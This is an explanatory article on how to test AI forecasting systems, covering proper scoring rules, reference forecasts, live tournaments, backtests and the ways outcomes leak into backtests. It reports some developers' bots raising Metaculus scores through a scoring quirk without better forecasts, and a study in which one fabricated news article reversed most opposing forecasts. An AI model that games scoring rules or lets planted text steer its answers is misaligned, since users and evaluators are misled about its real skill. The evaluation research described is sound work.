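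Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms as differences between scores. The method replaces each forecast with the share of events in its group that happened, so 80% becomes 50% and 10% becomes 21%. The corrected forecasts score 0.193. Reliability is the improvement from this correction (0.229 − 0.193), and Murphy's resolution is how much the corrected forecasts improve on always forecasting the base rate (0.210 − 0.193). The pass mark was 0.19, so this system would have narrowly failed even with perfect calibration.

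The distinction matters to a developer because, as Zhu and Ebert explain, statistical correction can repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. If the events a system forecasts at 80% happen only half the time, the developer can change its future 80% forecasts to 50%. This kind of correction can't help a system that gives the same forecast to events that happen and events that don't.

The split is less exact than it looks in the table. Real systems give many different probabilities, so the tester has to group similar ones, and the result depends on how. Siegert looked at 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the last. The reliability term was 0.022 with five groups, but 0.010 when he fitted a smooth curve to the same forecasts instead. In the extreme case where each forecast has its own group, each "corrected" forecast is simply the outcome, and any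 system appears to have perfect resolution. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* describes a milder form of this problem, in which a split computed from a sample overestimates how good a score recalibration could achieve.

### Why good calibration is not enough

Users want calibrated forecasts so that they can take a stated 70% at face value, but a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts are not difficult to produce if they don't have to be informative. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every morning will be calibrated, but the forecast won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. Some strategies even pass formal calibration tests with no knowledge of the subject.

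Paleka and colleagues give an example in which the less useful forecaster looks better calibrated. A conclave of 100 cardinals will elect one of them pope, and two forecasters give each cardinal a probability of being chosen. The first gives everyone 1% and is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 is elected. The second gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. Its calibration is worse, because one of the five front-runners (20%) is elected and none of the others are.

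Both proper scores correctly rank the forecaster who named front-runners above the one who gave everyone 1%. Their Brier scores are 0.0085 and 0.0099, respectively. Their logarithmic scores differ much more clearly, at 0.032 and 0.056.

Part of the trouble is that 100 questions about one conclave all depend on a single event. Exactly one of the five front-runners won, so the success rate in their group had to be 20% rather than the forecast 10%. If the front-runners won half of many such conclaves, each would win 10% of the time on average, and the forecasts would be calibrated. Paleka and colleagues add that a similar problem can arise even with unrelated questions. The example is a good reason not to use calibration alone to decide whether a system passes, but users still need to know if a system's 80% forecasts come true only half the time. Gneiting and Raftery say forecasts should be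 as sharp as possible, meaning concentrated on few outcomes, while staying calibrated.

### Rare events count for little

The Brier score also has a weakness when a test mixes easy and hard questions. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, 50 questions have a base rate of 50% and 50 questions about rare events have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who gives the base rate scores 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second, an average of about 0.149.

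Suppose one forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% to everything else, which lowers the average score to 0.125. A second forecaster knows nothing about rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions, roughly the score from giving one answer 82% each time and being right 82% of the time. The second forecaster's average is about 0.099. Predicting rare events perfectly improves the average about half as much as partial skill on the even-odds questions, because there was only 0.0475 to gain on each rare-event question.

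If the rare events are pandemics or wars, this ranking may be the opposite of what a user needs. The logarithmic score would rate the two forecasters nearly equal, with gains of 0.099 for the expert on rare events and 0.108 for the other. The tester can also report the two kinds of question separately to show which forecaster is better at each.

Brier scores from different question sets therefore cannot be compared directly. A score of 0.10 would be excellent on the even-odds questions but worse than forecasting the base rate on the rare ones. Gneiting and Raftery say scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. ForecastBench adjusts its scores for question difficulty because its systems do not all answer the same questions.

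### Skill scores

A skill score gives the result relative to a reference forecast. For the Brier score it is

skill = 1 − (system's score ÷ reference's score).

A perfect forecaster gets a skill of 1, the reference gets 0, and any forecaster worse than the reference gets a negative skill. In the 100-question example, the reference is the base rate, which scores 0.21, so the system that scored 0.145 has a skill of 0.31 and the one that scored 0.229 has a skill of −0.09.

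Dividing by the reference's score can make a proper score improper. If the tester takes the base rate from the test questions, the divisor depends on the outcomes. Errors then count most in samples where almost all or almost none of the events happened, so a forecaster can gain slightly by predicting as though such samples were more likely than they are. This advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, point out that the problem disappears if the base rate comes from other data. Subtracting the reference's score, as the pass rule in the 100-question example does, also avoids the problem, because the forecaster's predictions don't affect the amount subtracted.

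Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that, for a wide class of scores, a proper score cannot give all unskilled forecasts the same expected result, so skill has no single zero point. Probabilities drawn evenly at random from 0 to 1 have an expected Brier score of 0.333. The system that scored 0.229 has a skill of 0.31 against that reference, although it scored worse than a constant forecast of 30%. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a system to beat the best unskilled forecast available.

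### The base rate as a reference

Beating the base rate supports the claim that a system can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* with 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Six language models received only the wording of each question and had no search tool. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models from Anthropic beat the base rate's score of about 0.216, with scores between 0.183 and 0.192. The larger of two older Qwen models was statistically indistinguishable from the base rate, and the smaller scored worse than the base rate.

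The markets in the later half resolved on or after 30 June 2025. Li and colleagues list training cutoffs after that date for three of the four Claude models, so those models may have seen some of the answers. The fourth, Opus 4.1, has a listed cutoff of March 2025 and scored best, so leakage probably does not explain the whole lead.

A single base rate can also be too easy to beat. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine two islands where nobody can forecast the weather beyond its usual frequencies. The temperature is above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. A forecaster who always gives each island its own frequency scores 0.134. If the tester pools the islands, the base rate is 50% and scores 0.25, so the forecaster appears to have a skill of 0.46 despite knowing only each island's usual frequency. Hamill and Juras recommend using a separate base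 rate for each group.

Li and colleagues used a single base rate for nine subjects, from sport to weather. Some of the models' lead of 0.024 to 0.033 could therefore come from knowing that certain kinds of question usually resolve "no", which is real knowledge but less than most people mean by forecasting.

### Persistence

A persistence forecast is a prediction that things will stay as they are, for example that today's prime minister will still be in office next month. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy, 1992) names persistence and the long-run average as the usual naive references in weather forecasting.

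Whether the base rate or a forecast that repeats the last outcome is harder to beat depends on how often the outcome changes. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and the weather switches between wet and dry on one day in ten. A forecast of 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one scores 0.10, far better than the base rate's 0.21. If each day's weather is independent of the day before, the same rule is wrong on 42% of days and scores 0.42.

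Siegert shows with real data how much the choice of reference forecast can matter. He scored forecasts of average European summer temperatures with an extension of the Brier score to numerical quantities. The forecasts had an error of 0.138 degrees, compared with 0.215 for the long-run distribution of temperatures and 0.179 for a persistence forecast, which was based on the previous summer. Their skill was therefore 36% relative to the long-run distribution but 23% relative to persistence. Summers had been getting warmer, and the long-run distribution ignored the trend. Beating persistence supports the claim that a system can anticipate change, which matters on questions where the status quo usually holds.

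### Market prices

A market price is usually much harder to beat because traders have already used the base rate, the trend and the news. Beating it is evidence that the system's forecasts contain information the traders had missed. Li and colleagues did not make this comparison, which they list as a limitation, so their results do not show whether the models could match a market.

A comparison between a model and a market depends heavily on when the tester reads the market price. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares language models with Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Manifold's closing price reflects news up to the moment of resolution, but the models have no information from after their training cutoffs, so the study also uses the last price before each model's cutoff. On another benchmark, Prophet Arena, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) finds that several leading models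 did better than the market well before resolution, but that the market overtook them as resolution approached. A developer who could choose the comparison time after seeing the results could therefore probably choose whether the model or the market came out ahead.

A system can also score worse than the market price and still be useful. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that on a set of heavily traded markets, the price scored better than the AI system, but a blend with roughly a third of its weight on the system beat both. With equal weights, a blend's Brier score is the average of the two scores minus a quarter of the average squared difference between the forecasts. If the market scores 0.16, the system scores 0.18 and they always differ by 30 percentage points, the blend scores 0.17 − 0.0225 = 0.1475. Adding information to the market price is therefore a weaker claim than beating it, and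 needs its own pass rule.

A system can match the market price by copying it, so Paleka and colleagues propose that ambitious benchmarks measure how much better a system forecasts than the human crowd. The tester can then show the system the price. A plan that uses a market as its reference should state which market it uses, when the tester reads the price, and whether the system may see it.

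## Should the test wait for the future or replay the past?

A backtest is quicker than a live test, but it may leak outcomes, which a live test cannot do. After seeing a result, the tester can also repeat a backtest with a different model, prompt or search tool, but gets only one attempt at a live test.

### A live season at Metaculus

FutureEval, the live benchmark run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, has three parts. For the leaderboard, Metaculus runs all major AI models with one simple prompt on most of its open questions. In the bot tournaments, outside developers enter their own systems for prize money. The human baselines come from the platform's ordinary users and from hand-picked forecasters, called Pros, who answer about 100 of the tournament questions each season.

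Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament that ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026, with 173 bots. Metaculus released a new batch of questions each week, one every two hours, and each question stayed open for 90 minutes. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions.

Ten Pros answered 99 of the scored questions, drawn at random from the weekly batches. They had three days for each question and could discuss their forecasts with one another. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

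Metaculus then compared the combined forecast of the Pros with that of the ten best bots. It chose those ten by their scores on the questions the Pros had not answered. If it had chosen them on the shared questions, it would have favoured bots that were merely lucky on those questions. The comparison uses a head-to-head score, which for an event that happens is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability).

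If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the Pros gave it 70%, the bots get −15.4. This score is the difference between the two groups' logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. Using the difference lets Metaculus average over easy and hard questions without rewarding either side for an easy set.

Metaculus (2026) expected most of the spring questions to resolve by 8 May and the last ones by 31 May, so a developer who entered a new bot in early January had to wait four to five months for the full result. A smaller tournament, MiniBench, has about 60 questions over two weeks. Software writes and resolves its questions, and Metaculus expects the results to be slightly noisier.

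The main tournament also differs from the harness in section 1 because developers may update their bots during the season. A bot's final rank can therefore reflect several versions. Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged throughout, so their scores are better evidence about particular models.

Bots can gain points by tricks even without a leak. For example, a question about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month accepted forecasts on a continuous scale, though the answer had to be a whole number. On questions like this, some developers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised the score without improving the forecast. Metaculus has to convert such questions to a format that allows only whole numbers.

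A live test allows controlled comparisons if the tester runs the versions side by side. Metaculus entered each of eight models twice, once with standard settings and once with more reasoning before each answer. The version with more reasoning scored better in all eight pairs. If the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 256 times, but the pairs answered the same questions, so they were not fully independent. The tester also has to plan each comparison before the questions close, because new versions can't be added to the test afterward.

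### A replay in a few hours

A backtest removes this limit. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes BTF-3, the third edition of the company's benchmark Bench to the Future. It has 1,907 resolved questions, 1,515 with yes-or-no answers and 392 with numeric answers. All the BTF-3 results below are FutureSearch's own, and the company uses the benchmark to improve a forecaster it sells.

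A run has four steps:

1. The benchmark gives the system a question and a simulated current date, before the question resolved.
2. The system searches a frozen collection of tens of thousands of web pages, which the company gathered for that question before it resolved. The server refuses to return any document from after the simulated date, whatever the system asks for.
3. After dozens of searches, the system commits to a probability or, for a number, a probability distribution.
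4. The benchmark scores the forecast immediately against the recorded outcome.

A forecast costs about $1 with a leading model, so a full run costs roughly $2,000. The scores arrive within hours.

Every version of a system gets the same questions and the same pages, so FutureSearch can subtract one version's score from another's on each question. This removes most of the effect of question difficulty.

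FutureSearch used such reruns to test agent software, the program around a model that carries out its searches and limits how many steps it can take. The company ran the same models with the same prompts in its own software and in the software that the models' vendors supply. It combined the Brier score with a similar score for numbers, and lower is better:

| Model and reasoning setting | Change in score when moved to the vendor's software |
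|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.009 better, at about four times the cost |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | No significant change |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 0.007 worse |

The loss in the last row came from long-range questions. The two programs tied on questions forecast 30 days ahead, but at 60 days the vendor's software had a Brier score of 0.154, compared with about 0.145 for FutureSearch's own. The vendor's software did better on 51% of the individual questions, but its bad misses were larger.

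A developer who had tested only GPT-5.5 might have concluded that vendors' software is better in general. The claim "Claude Opus 4.8 forecasts well" is also incomplete, because how well the model forecasts can depend on the agent software.

### Replaying the news day by day

In BTF-3 the system answers each question once, but real forecasters revise their answers as news arrives. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) is a backtest that replays 88 days of news in order. The system starts with an archive of about 7 million articles and 330 questions about events between January and March 2026. On each simulated day new articles enter the archive, and the system can search them and revise any forecast before moving to the next day. When a question resolves, the system sees the answer and can learn from it.

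The questions are open-ended, so a system asked who will win an election has to come up with the candidates itself. It can name up to five, with a probability for each. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors, counting the correct answer as 0% if the system did not name it. Giving no answer scores 0. A system that puts 60% on a wrong name and nothing on the right one scores 1 − (0.36 + 1) = −0.36.

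The best system, GPT-5.5, gave its highest probability to the right answer on 25% of the questions. A random guess at an open question is almost always wrong, so this figure shouldn't be judged like accuracy on yes/no questions, where a coin flip gets half right. More worryingly, the open-weight models (those whose makers publish the model itself) scored below 0 in their recommended software, which is worse than they would have done by not answering.

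When Goel and colleagues reran the simulation without the daily arrival of articles, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9%, so the model had been using the incoming news. When they instead asked it each question separately, one day before the question resolved, its accuracy rose to 31.2%. It had access to the same news by that point in the day-by-day run, so it had failed to use some of what it could have found.

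The experiment with separate questions does not explain why GPT-5.5 did better. The model had no earlier forecasts to stick to, but it also had only one question to answer. Either change could have helped, so a rerun is most informative when the tester changes one thing at a time. Another rerun makes it more plausible that the lack of earlier forecasts helped. Goel and colleagues started several models from the forecasts of the weakest one. None of them recovered to a score of 0 by the end, although they kept receiving feedback that their resolved forecasts were scoring below it.

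### Adding one false article

A replay also lets the tester change the evidence. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how far a single false news report can move a forecast. They built frozen archives of real news from nine periods in 2026 and removed passages that gave away outcomes. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 of the kind found on prediction markets. For each question they chose a direction in advance, and a language model wrote one article about an invented event that supported it. They then compared the system's forecasts on each question with and without this article among the texts it read.

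Adding the article reversed 82% of the forecasts that had originally pointed the other way on the share questions, and 74% on the prediction-market questions. Some forecasts would have changed anyway, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. When Zhang and Stadie reran the share questions without the article, 17% of the opposing forecasts reversed. Without such a rerun, a tester will mistake some ordinary variation for an effect of the change being tested.

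They also put a real article in the same position to check whether any new text would have the same effect. The table shows the share of forecasts that led to a different decision, such as "up" instead of "down".

| Article added | Share-price questions | Prediction-market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 64% | 52% |
| Genuine | 22% | 17% |

Most of the shift therefore came from the false claim. These figures describe what happens after a system reads the article, but a system may never find it. When Zhang and Stadie only added the article to the archive, their reconstruction of AIA Forecaster reversed 22% to 63% of opposing forecasts, with the lowest rate on sports and the highest on politics.

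Average accuracy barely changed, because the article improved the forecasts when its direction happened to be right and made them worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. An ordinary harness, which measures only the average score, would not have detected the problem.

A tester running a live test could have slipped the article into the search results of one copy of a system and not another. But if the tester had thought of the genuine-article control a month later, the question would probably have resolved and the news would have changed. A frozen archive lets the tester add a control at any time.

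### What the system is allowed to read

A frozen archive can also make a system look worse than it is, because the system can read only what someone collected. This may have happened to GPT-5.5, whose forecasts about the next prime minister of Nepal lagged slightly behind Polymarket prices. Goel and colleagues attribute the lag to the lack of social media posts in their archive.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tried to reduce this handicap by adding results from the live web. Its benchmark, FABench, asks 287 yes/no questions as of 1 July 2026. Half of each set of results comes from an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before that date, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. The other half comes from a current search engine. A language model checks each web page for information published after 1 July and withholds the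 whole page if it finds any or cannot tell. The model is given neither the question nor the answer, so it cannot favour pages that point to the right outcome. In the runs that used only the web, it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages.

Wang and colleagues tested eight models without search, with each source alone, and with both. They report an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Search with both sources raised the index for every model, by 3.4 points on average. The Brier score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the models that gained most, improved from 0.214 to 0.176.

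The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the average gain. That part cannot come from later news, since every page in the archive was saved before the forecast date. The rest could come from useful pages that the archive lacked or from leaks that the checking model missed. This remaining gain was too small to distinguish from chance for any single model.

The web helped most with questions about technology, health and culture. Many of these are about whether a product launch or drug approval will happen on schedule, and the best evidence is often on the company's or regulator's site. A test that uses only a news archive will therefore probably underrate a system on such questions.

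On 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, six of the eight models came close to the market when they could search, and the best three scored slightly above it. Without search, all eight scored below the market. The comparison is uneven because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to answer some political questions, and FABench scored them only on the rest. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the 287 questions were written with the outcomes visible, which could have influenced their content.

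FABench has a practical advantage over BTF-3 because it can build a new set for any past date that its news archive covers, whereas FutureSearch has to collect pages while a question is still open. Wang and colleagues also criticise the search tool in BTF-2, the previous edition of FutureSearch's benchmark, because it ranked pages using a live Google search, so the same query could give different results on different days. If BTF-3 still works this way, a difference between two runs a month apart may come partly from changed search results rather than from the change being tested.

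### Whether backtest scores carry over to live tests

Backtesting is useful only if systems that do well in a backtest also do well live. FutureSearch says it checked this and found that backtest rankings track live ones, but its article gives no figures and refers readers to a separate paper. It also reports that its own system, developed mostly on BTF-3, ranked first of 163 bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament at the time of writing. That is good evidence that work on a backtest can produce a strong live forecaster, but it does not show that the backtest would rank the other 162 bots correctly.

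*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison using financial questions, such as how a share price will react to an earnings report. It divided the questions into three groups: those whose outcomes were known before the model's training cutoff, those whose outcomes became known after the cutoff but before the test, and those that were still open.

Three models answered questions from the Chinese, American and Hong Kong markets. In 25 of 27 comparisons, they scored better on outcomes from before their training cutoff than on later ones. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models remembered some of the answers. The older questions may also have been easier, but using them as evidence of forecasting ability would still be risky.

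Liu and colleagues then compared backtests on outcomes from after the cutoff with live tests, using American questions and three ways of controlling the search tool. The backtest scores were higher on average, which means better performance on this scale.

| Control on the search tool | Average gap between backtest and live scores |
|---|---|
| No date checks | 0.120 |
| Only pages dated before the forecast | 0.062 |
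| Date limit, plus a language model that rejects pages with later information | 0.029 |

The largest gap was for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the direction of price reactions. It was 0.231 without date checks. The date limit alone only reduced it to 0.188, while both controls together reduced it to 0.008.

The backtests came close to the live results under the strictest control. But this finding rests on three models, three kinds of task and one-week windows, and the live week may have been harder or easier than the backtest week. The language model also filtered out pages whose timing was unclear. Some of these were probably legitimate, and losing them could have lowered the backtest scores and narrowed the gap for the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues call the backtest a practical proxy, not a substitute for live evaluation.

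How much a remaining leak matters depends on the claim being tested. If a developer compares two versions of a system and the leak raises both scores equally, it doesn't affect the difference between them. It does affect the difference if one version searches more thoroughly and finds more of the leaked pages.

A comparison with a base rate or an old market price has no such protection, because a leak improves the system's score and leaves the reference forecast unchanged. In the 100-question example, the reference scores 0.21 and the system needs 0.19 or lower to pass. Suppose the system would score 0.199 without a leak, and so fail. If the answers to five questions leak, and its squared error on those would have averaged 0.2, its score falls to 0.189 and it passes.

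A developer can therefore reasonably use a backtest to choose between versions, then freeze the chosen one and test it live to see whether it beats the reference. FutureSearch similarly tries out changes on BTF-3 but treats outside tournaments as the authoritative test, partly because a team can overfit a benchmark it uses repeatedly.

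## How does the outcome leak into a backtest, and can the leak be measured?

The outcome of a past event can reach a backtested system through search results, the model's training or the choice of questions. Closing one of these routes may leave the others open. For example, the frozen archive in BTF-3 keeps later web pages away from the system, but it can't remove outcomes the model learned in training.

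### Questions that could resolve only one way

In 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" was a sensible forecasting question. Paleka and colleagues imagine a tester who puts it into a backtest in 2025, after her death. A system that realises the test takes place in 2025 can answer correctly without knowing anything about the queen's health. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a question that had already resolved by 2025 must have resolved "no".

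A backtest can leak the outcome when the tester keeps only resolved questions and one answer can arrive sooner than the other. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. For example, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve "yes" at any time before 2036 but cannot resolve "no" until then, so if the question appears in an earlier backtest, the answer must be "yes".

They found such questions in published datasets. At least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. Newer datasets may be cleaner, but even these shares can matter. Suppose a system would normally average a Brier score of 0.2 on such questions but instead gets them all right with certainty. Its overall score improves by about 0.008 if they make up 3.8% of the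 test. If they make up 10%, it improves by 0.02, which is the whole margin required in the 100-question example.

The tester can prevent this by using a question only after its deadline has passed, even if the event happened early. That reduces the supply of questions. The one about Sudan, for example, could not be used until 2036.

Questions written after the event can leak the outcome less obviously, because news reports mostly cover things that happened and include details nobody would have asked about beforehand. Paleka and colleagues cite a question from a dataset built from news articles, about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on one block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. They estimate that over 90% of that dataset is too specific to have been asked in advance, though they admit this is subjective. They also found that weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy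 on its yes/no questions by using shortcuts in them.

The same method leaves out questions that a live forecaster would have faced. If a company shuts down early in 2025, journalists write little about it afterwards, so a question about its revenue later that year will probably never enter the dataset. Someone forecasting in 2024 could easily have been asked about that revenue and been badly wrong.

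### Search results with later information

Many backtests rely on a search engine's date filter to hide pages published after the as-of date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using the day each question opened as its as-of date. They collected about 100 pages per question with Google's date filter on, and did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model with access to the outcome then graded each page for information from after the as-of date.

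| What at least one page contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| A major clue or the answer | 71% of questions | 81% of questions |
| The answer itself | 41% of questions | 55% of questions |

About a third of all pages contained some information from after the as-of date. The language model's grades are approximate. On a sample of 134 pages, they matched human annotators' grades exactly 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

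One question, posed in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database that dated from 2017 but included launches up to 2023, because its owners had kept updating it. The filter also let through a 2016 article whose text didn't reveal the outcome, but a box of related articles on the same page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

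Checking the date printed on a page does not prevent every leak. A page about NATO gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland joined in 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by what it omits. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries up to 2025, and it showed no war.

A page unchanged since the as-of date can still leak later information through its position in the search results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. They cannot prove that later events caused this ranking, though it seems likely. Deleting pages with later information would not help, because these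 pages contain none. A tester could use a simple keyword search or an old ranking model instead, but would probably get worse search results.

El Lahib and colleagues tested how much leaked pages help by giving different groups of pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They used 93 yes/no questions from 2025, after the model's training cutoff, so the model should not have known the outcomes.

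| Pages the model received | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with a major clue or the answer | 0.108 |

The clean pages made almost no difference, so this model gained from search only when the pages leaked. However, the drop to 0.108 is probably larger than the effect in an ordinary backtest, because El Lahib and colleagues chose the 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer, and they removed the clean pages that would normally surround it. On average, 2.6 of the roughly 100 pages for each question gave the answer, so a system that read five pages at random would find the answer at most 12% of the time. Real systems would probably find it more often because they look for the most relevant pages.

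Leakage was worse for older as-of dates because website owners had more time to update their pages. Of the pages found with Google, 46% of those for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) added a second check to a date-limited search. A separate language model reads the title, address, date and excerpt of each result and removes any result with information from after the as-of date. Like the checking model in FABench, it is given neither the question nor the answer. An audit found leakage in 1.37% of the results that remained.

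That is far below the one-third that El Lahib and colleagues found, but the second check may not account for the whole difference, because Ma and colleagues also used a different search engine, looked at excerpts instead of whole pages, and set the as-of date to the day before the outcome.

The share of forecasts exposed to a leak can also be higher than the share of search results that leak. Each forecast in this benchmark can draw on 20 results, five from each of four searches. If each result independently has a 1.37% chance of leaking, a forecast that uses all 20 has a 24% chance of including at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower this figure, and many leaks would not reveal the outcome.

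Removing pages can also inflate a system's score. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article updated after the event may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version, but the backtested system sees neither the original nor the update.

### Training cutoffs

Developers publish a training cutoff to warn users that a model's knowledge may be out of date, not to guarantee to testers that it has seen nothing later. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a version of GPT-4o whose stated cutoff was October 2023. The model could not identify a meeting when a user asked for the date Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November.

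This may not be a leak, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit and the model could have guessed the date. But a stated cutoff may cover only the main training text, and developers often train a model further on more recent data. The instructions a company adds to its product can also contain news. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

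A model cannot have learned outcomes from after its release unless someone later changes its weights or instructions. The release date is therefore a safer limit than the stated cutoff. For testers who have to rely on the cutoff, Paleka and colleagues suggest adding a buffer of a few months. Ma and colleagues accept a question for a given model only if the question's as-of date is on or after the model's cutoff. They record excluded questions separately, so that a model with a recent cutoff does not lose points for questions it was not allowed to answer. The drawback is that fewer of the existing questions can be used with each new model.

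Telling the model to ignore what it knows takes less work but is unreliable. Ma and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models prompted with a past date or told to disregard known outcomes did not reliably set aside later knowledge.

### Why a comparison across the cutoff fails

A common check for leaked outcomes compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before its cutoff with its scores on later ones. If the model does better on the earlier questions, the tester suspects that it reproduced answers from its training data. Liu and colleagues drew this conclusion from their results in *FinForesight*.

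Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a similar check on five leading models where it should have found no leakage, because every question had resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff. They split each model's questions into an older and a newer half and measured how much the model's forecasts improved on the human crowd's Brier score in each. For four of the five models, the improvement was significantly larger on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester who relied on this check would have wrongly concluded that those four had memorised outcomes.

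The stated cutoffs could be wrong. To test this, Zhang and Stadie compared all five models on the same period, from March to July 2026. The gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. If one model had seen data from well after its stated cutoff, its gap should have stood out. The original gaps seem to have depended mainly on how long a period the questions covered.

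Zhang and Stadie separate a backtest score into skill, recency and leakage. Skill is the forecasting ability that the tester wants to measure. Recency is legitimate information that depends on how close the event is to the model's training cutoff. A model trained on data up to December 2025 has more background information on an event in January 2026 than on one in September 2026. Leakage is information about the outcome itself, or about later events that point to it. Recency and leakage both change around the cutoff, so a gap in scores between earlier and later questions can come from either.

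They also prove that no amount of ordinary backtest data can separate them. Let m be the model's average Brier score on questions from before the cutoff, and let m₀ be the score it would have had on the same questions using only legitimate information. The inflation from leakage is B = m₀ − m. The tester can observe m but not m₀. If the tester assumes only that leakage never worsens the average score and that it stops at the cutoff, then all that follows is

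0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − m.

If a model scores 0.12 on a backtest, leakage could have improved its score by anything from 0 to 0.88. The score without leakage could be any value from 0.12 to 1, and the forecasts and outcomes would be the same in every case, so they cannot rule out any of these values. Adding more questions makes the measured score more precise but does not narrow this range.

The upper end is unrealistic, since it describes a model that would have been certain and wrong every time without the leak. If the model would have done no worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, the inflation is at most 0.13. That is still more than six times the 0.02 margin in the 100-question example. The assumption is reasonable, but it comes from outside the data, and an overconfident model can violate it.

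Equal scores on both sides of the cutoff do not show that a backtest is free of leakage. A model that scores 0.15 on both sides may have no leakage, or it may be worse at the older questions and leakage may have improved its score on them from 0.19 to 0.15.

### How much a partial leak is worth

A model does not have to remember an outcome fully to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome. With w = 0 nothing leaks, and with w = 1 the model gives the right answer with certainty. If the honest forecast is h and the outcome is y, the model's forecast is

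(1 − w)h + wy.

Its distance from the outcome is therefore (1 − w) times the honest distance. The Brier score squares this distance, so an honest score of b becomes (1 − w)²b. The leak has improved the score by

b − (1 − w)²b = b(1 − (1 − w)²).

The largest improvement any leak could give is b. The improvement is already 51% of b when w is 0.3, and it rises to 75% when w is 0.5.

Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would give 30% to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.49. If the model has partly memorized the outcome, its forecast might move halfway to 100%, to 65%. That forecast does not look like the result of a leak, but it lowers the score to 0.1225, an improvement of 0.3675. Six such questions among 100 would improve the average by 0.022. In the 100-question example, that would be enough for a system that otherwise only ties with the base rate to pass.

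The same partial memory improves the score little on a question that the model would have got right anyway. If the forecast without the leak is 90%, the Brier score is 0.01, and a leak with w = 0.5 improves it by only 0.0075. Leakage therefore matters most for surprising outcomes, provided the model remembers them. This means an average leakage rate can mislead. Leaks on 5% of the questions may distort the backtest more than leaks on 20% if the 5% include the biggest surprises.

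The formula leaves out leaked information that misleads the model. For instance, a model might remember a false early report of an election result, which would worsen its score.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Since the scores alone cannot measure leakage, Zhang and Stadie add outside information. Their simplest method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, needs only the training cutoff date. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events move further from its training data, but its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If the Brier score suddenly gets worse at the cutoff, the size of the jump estimates the leakage just before it.

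The method assumes that the score would not jump at the cutoff without leakage. This assumption would fail if a question platform happened to add a batch of harder questions that same week. The jump also measures leakage only near the cutoff, so correcting the score on questions from a year earlier requires a further assumption about how the score without leakage changes over time.

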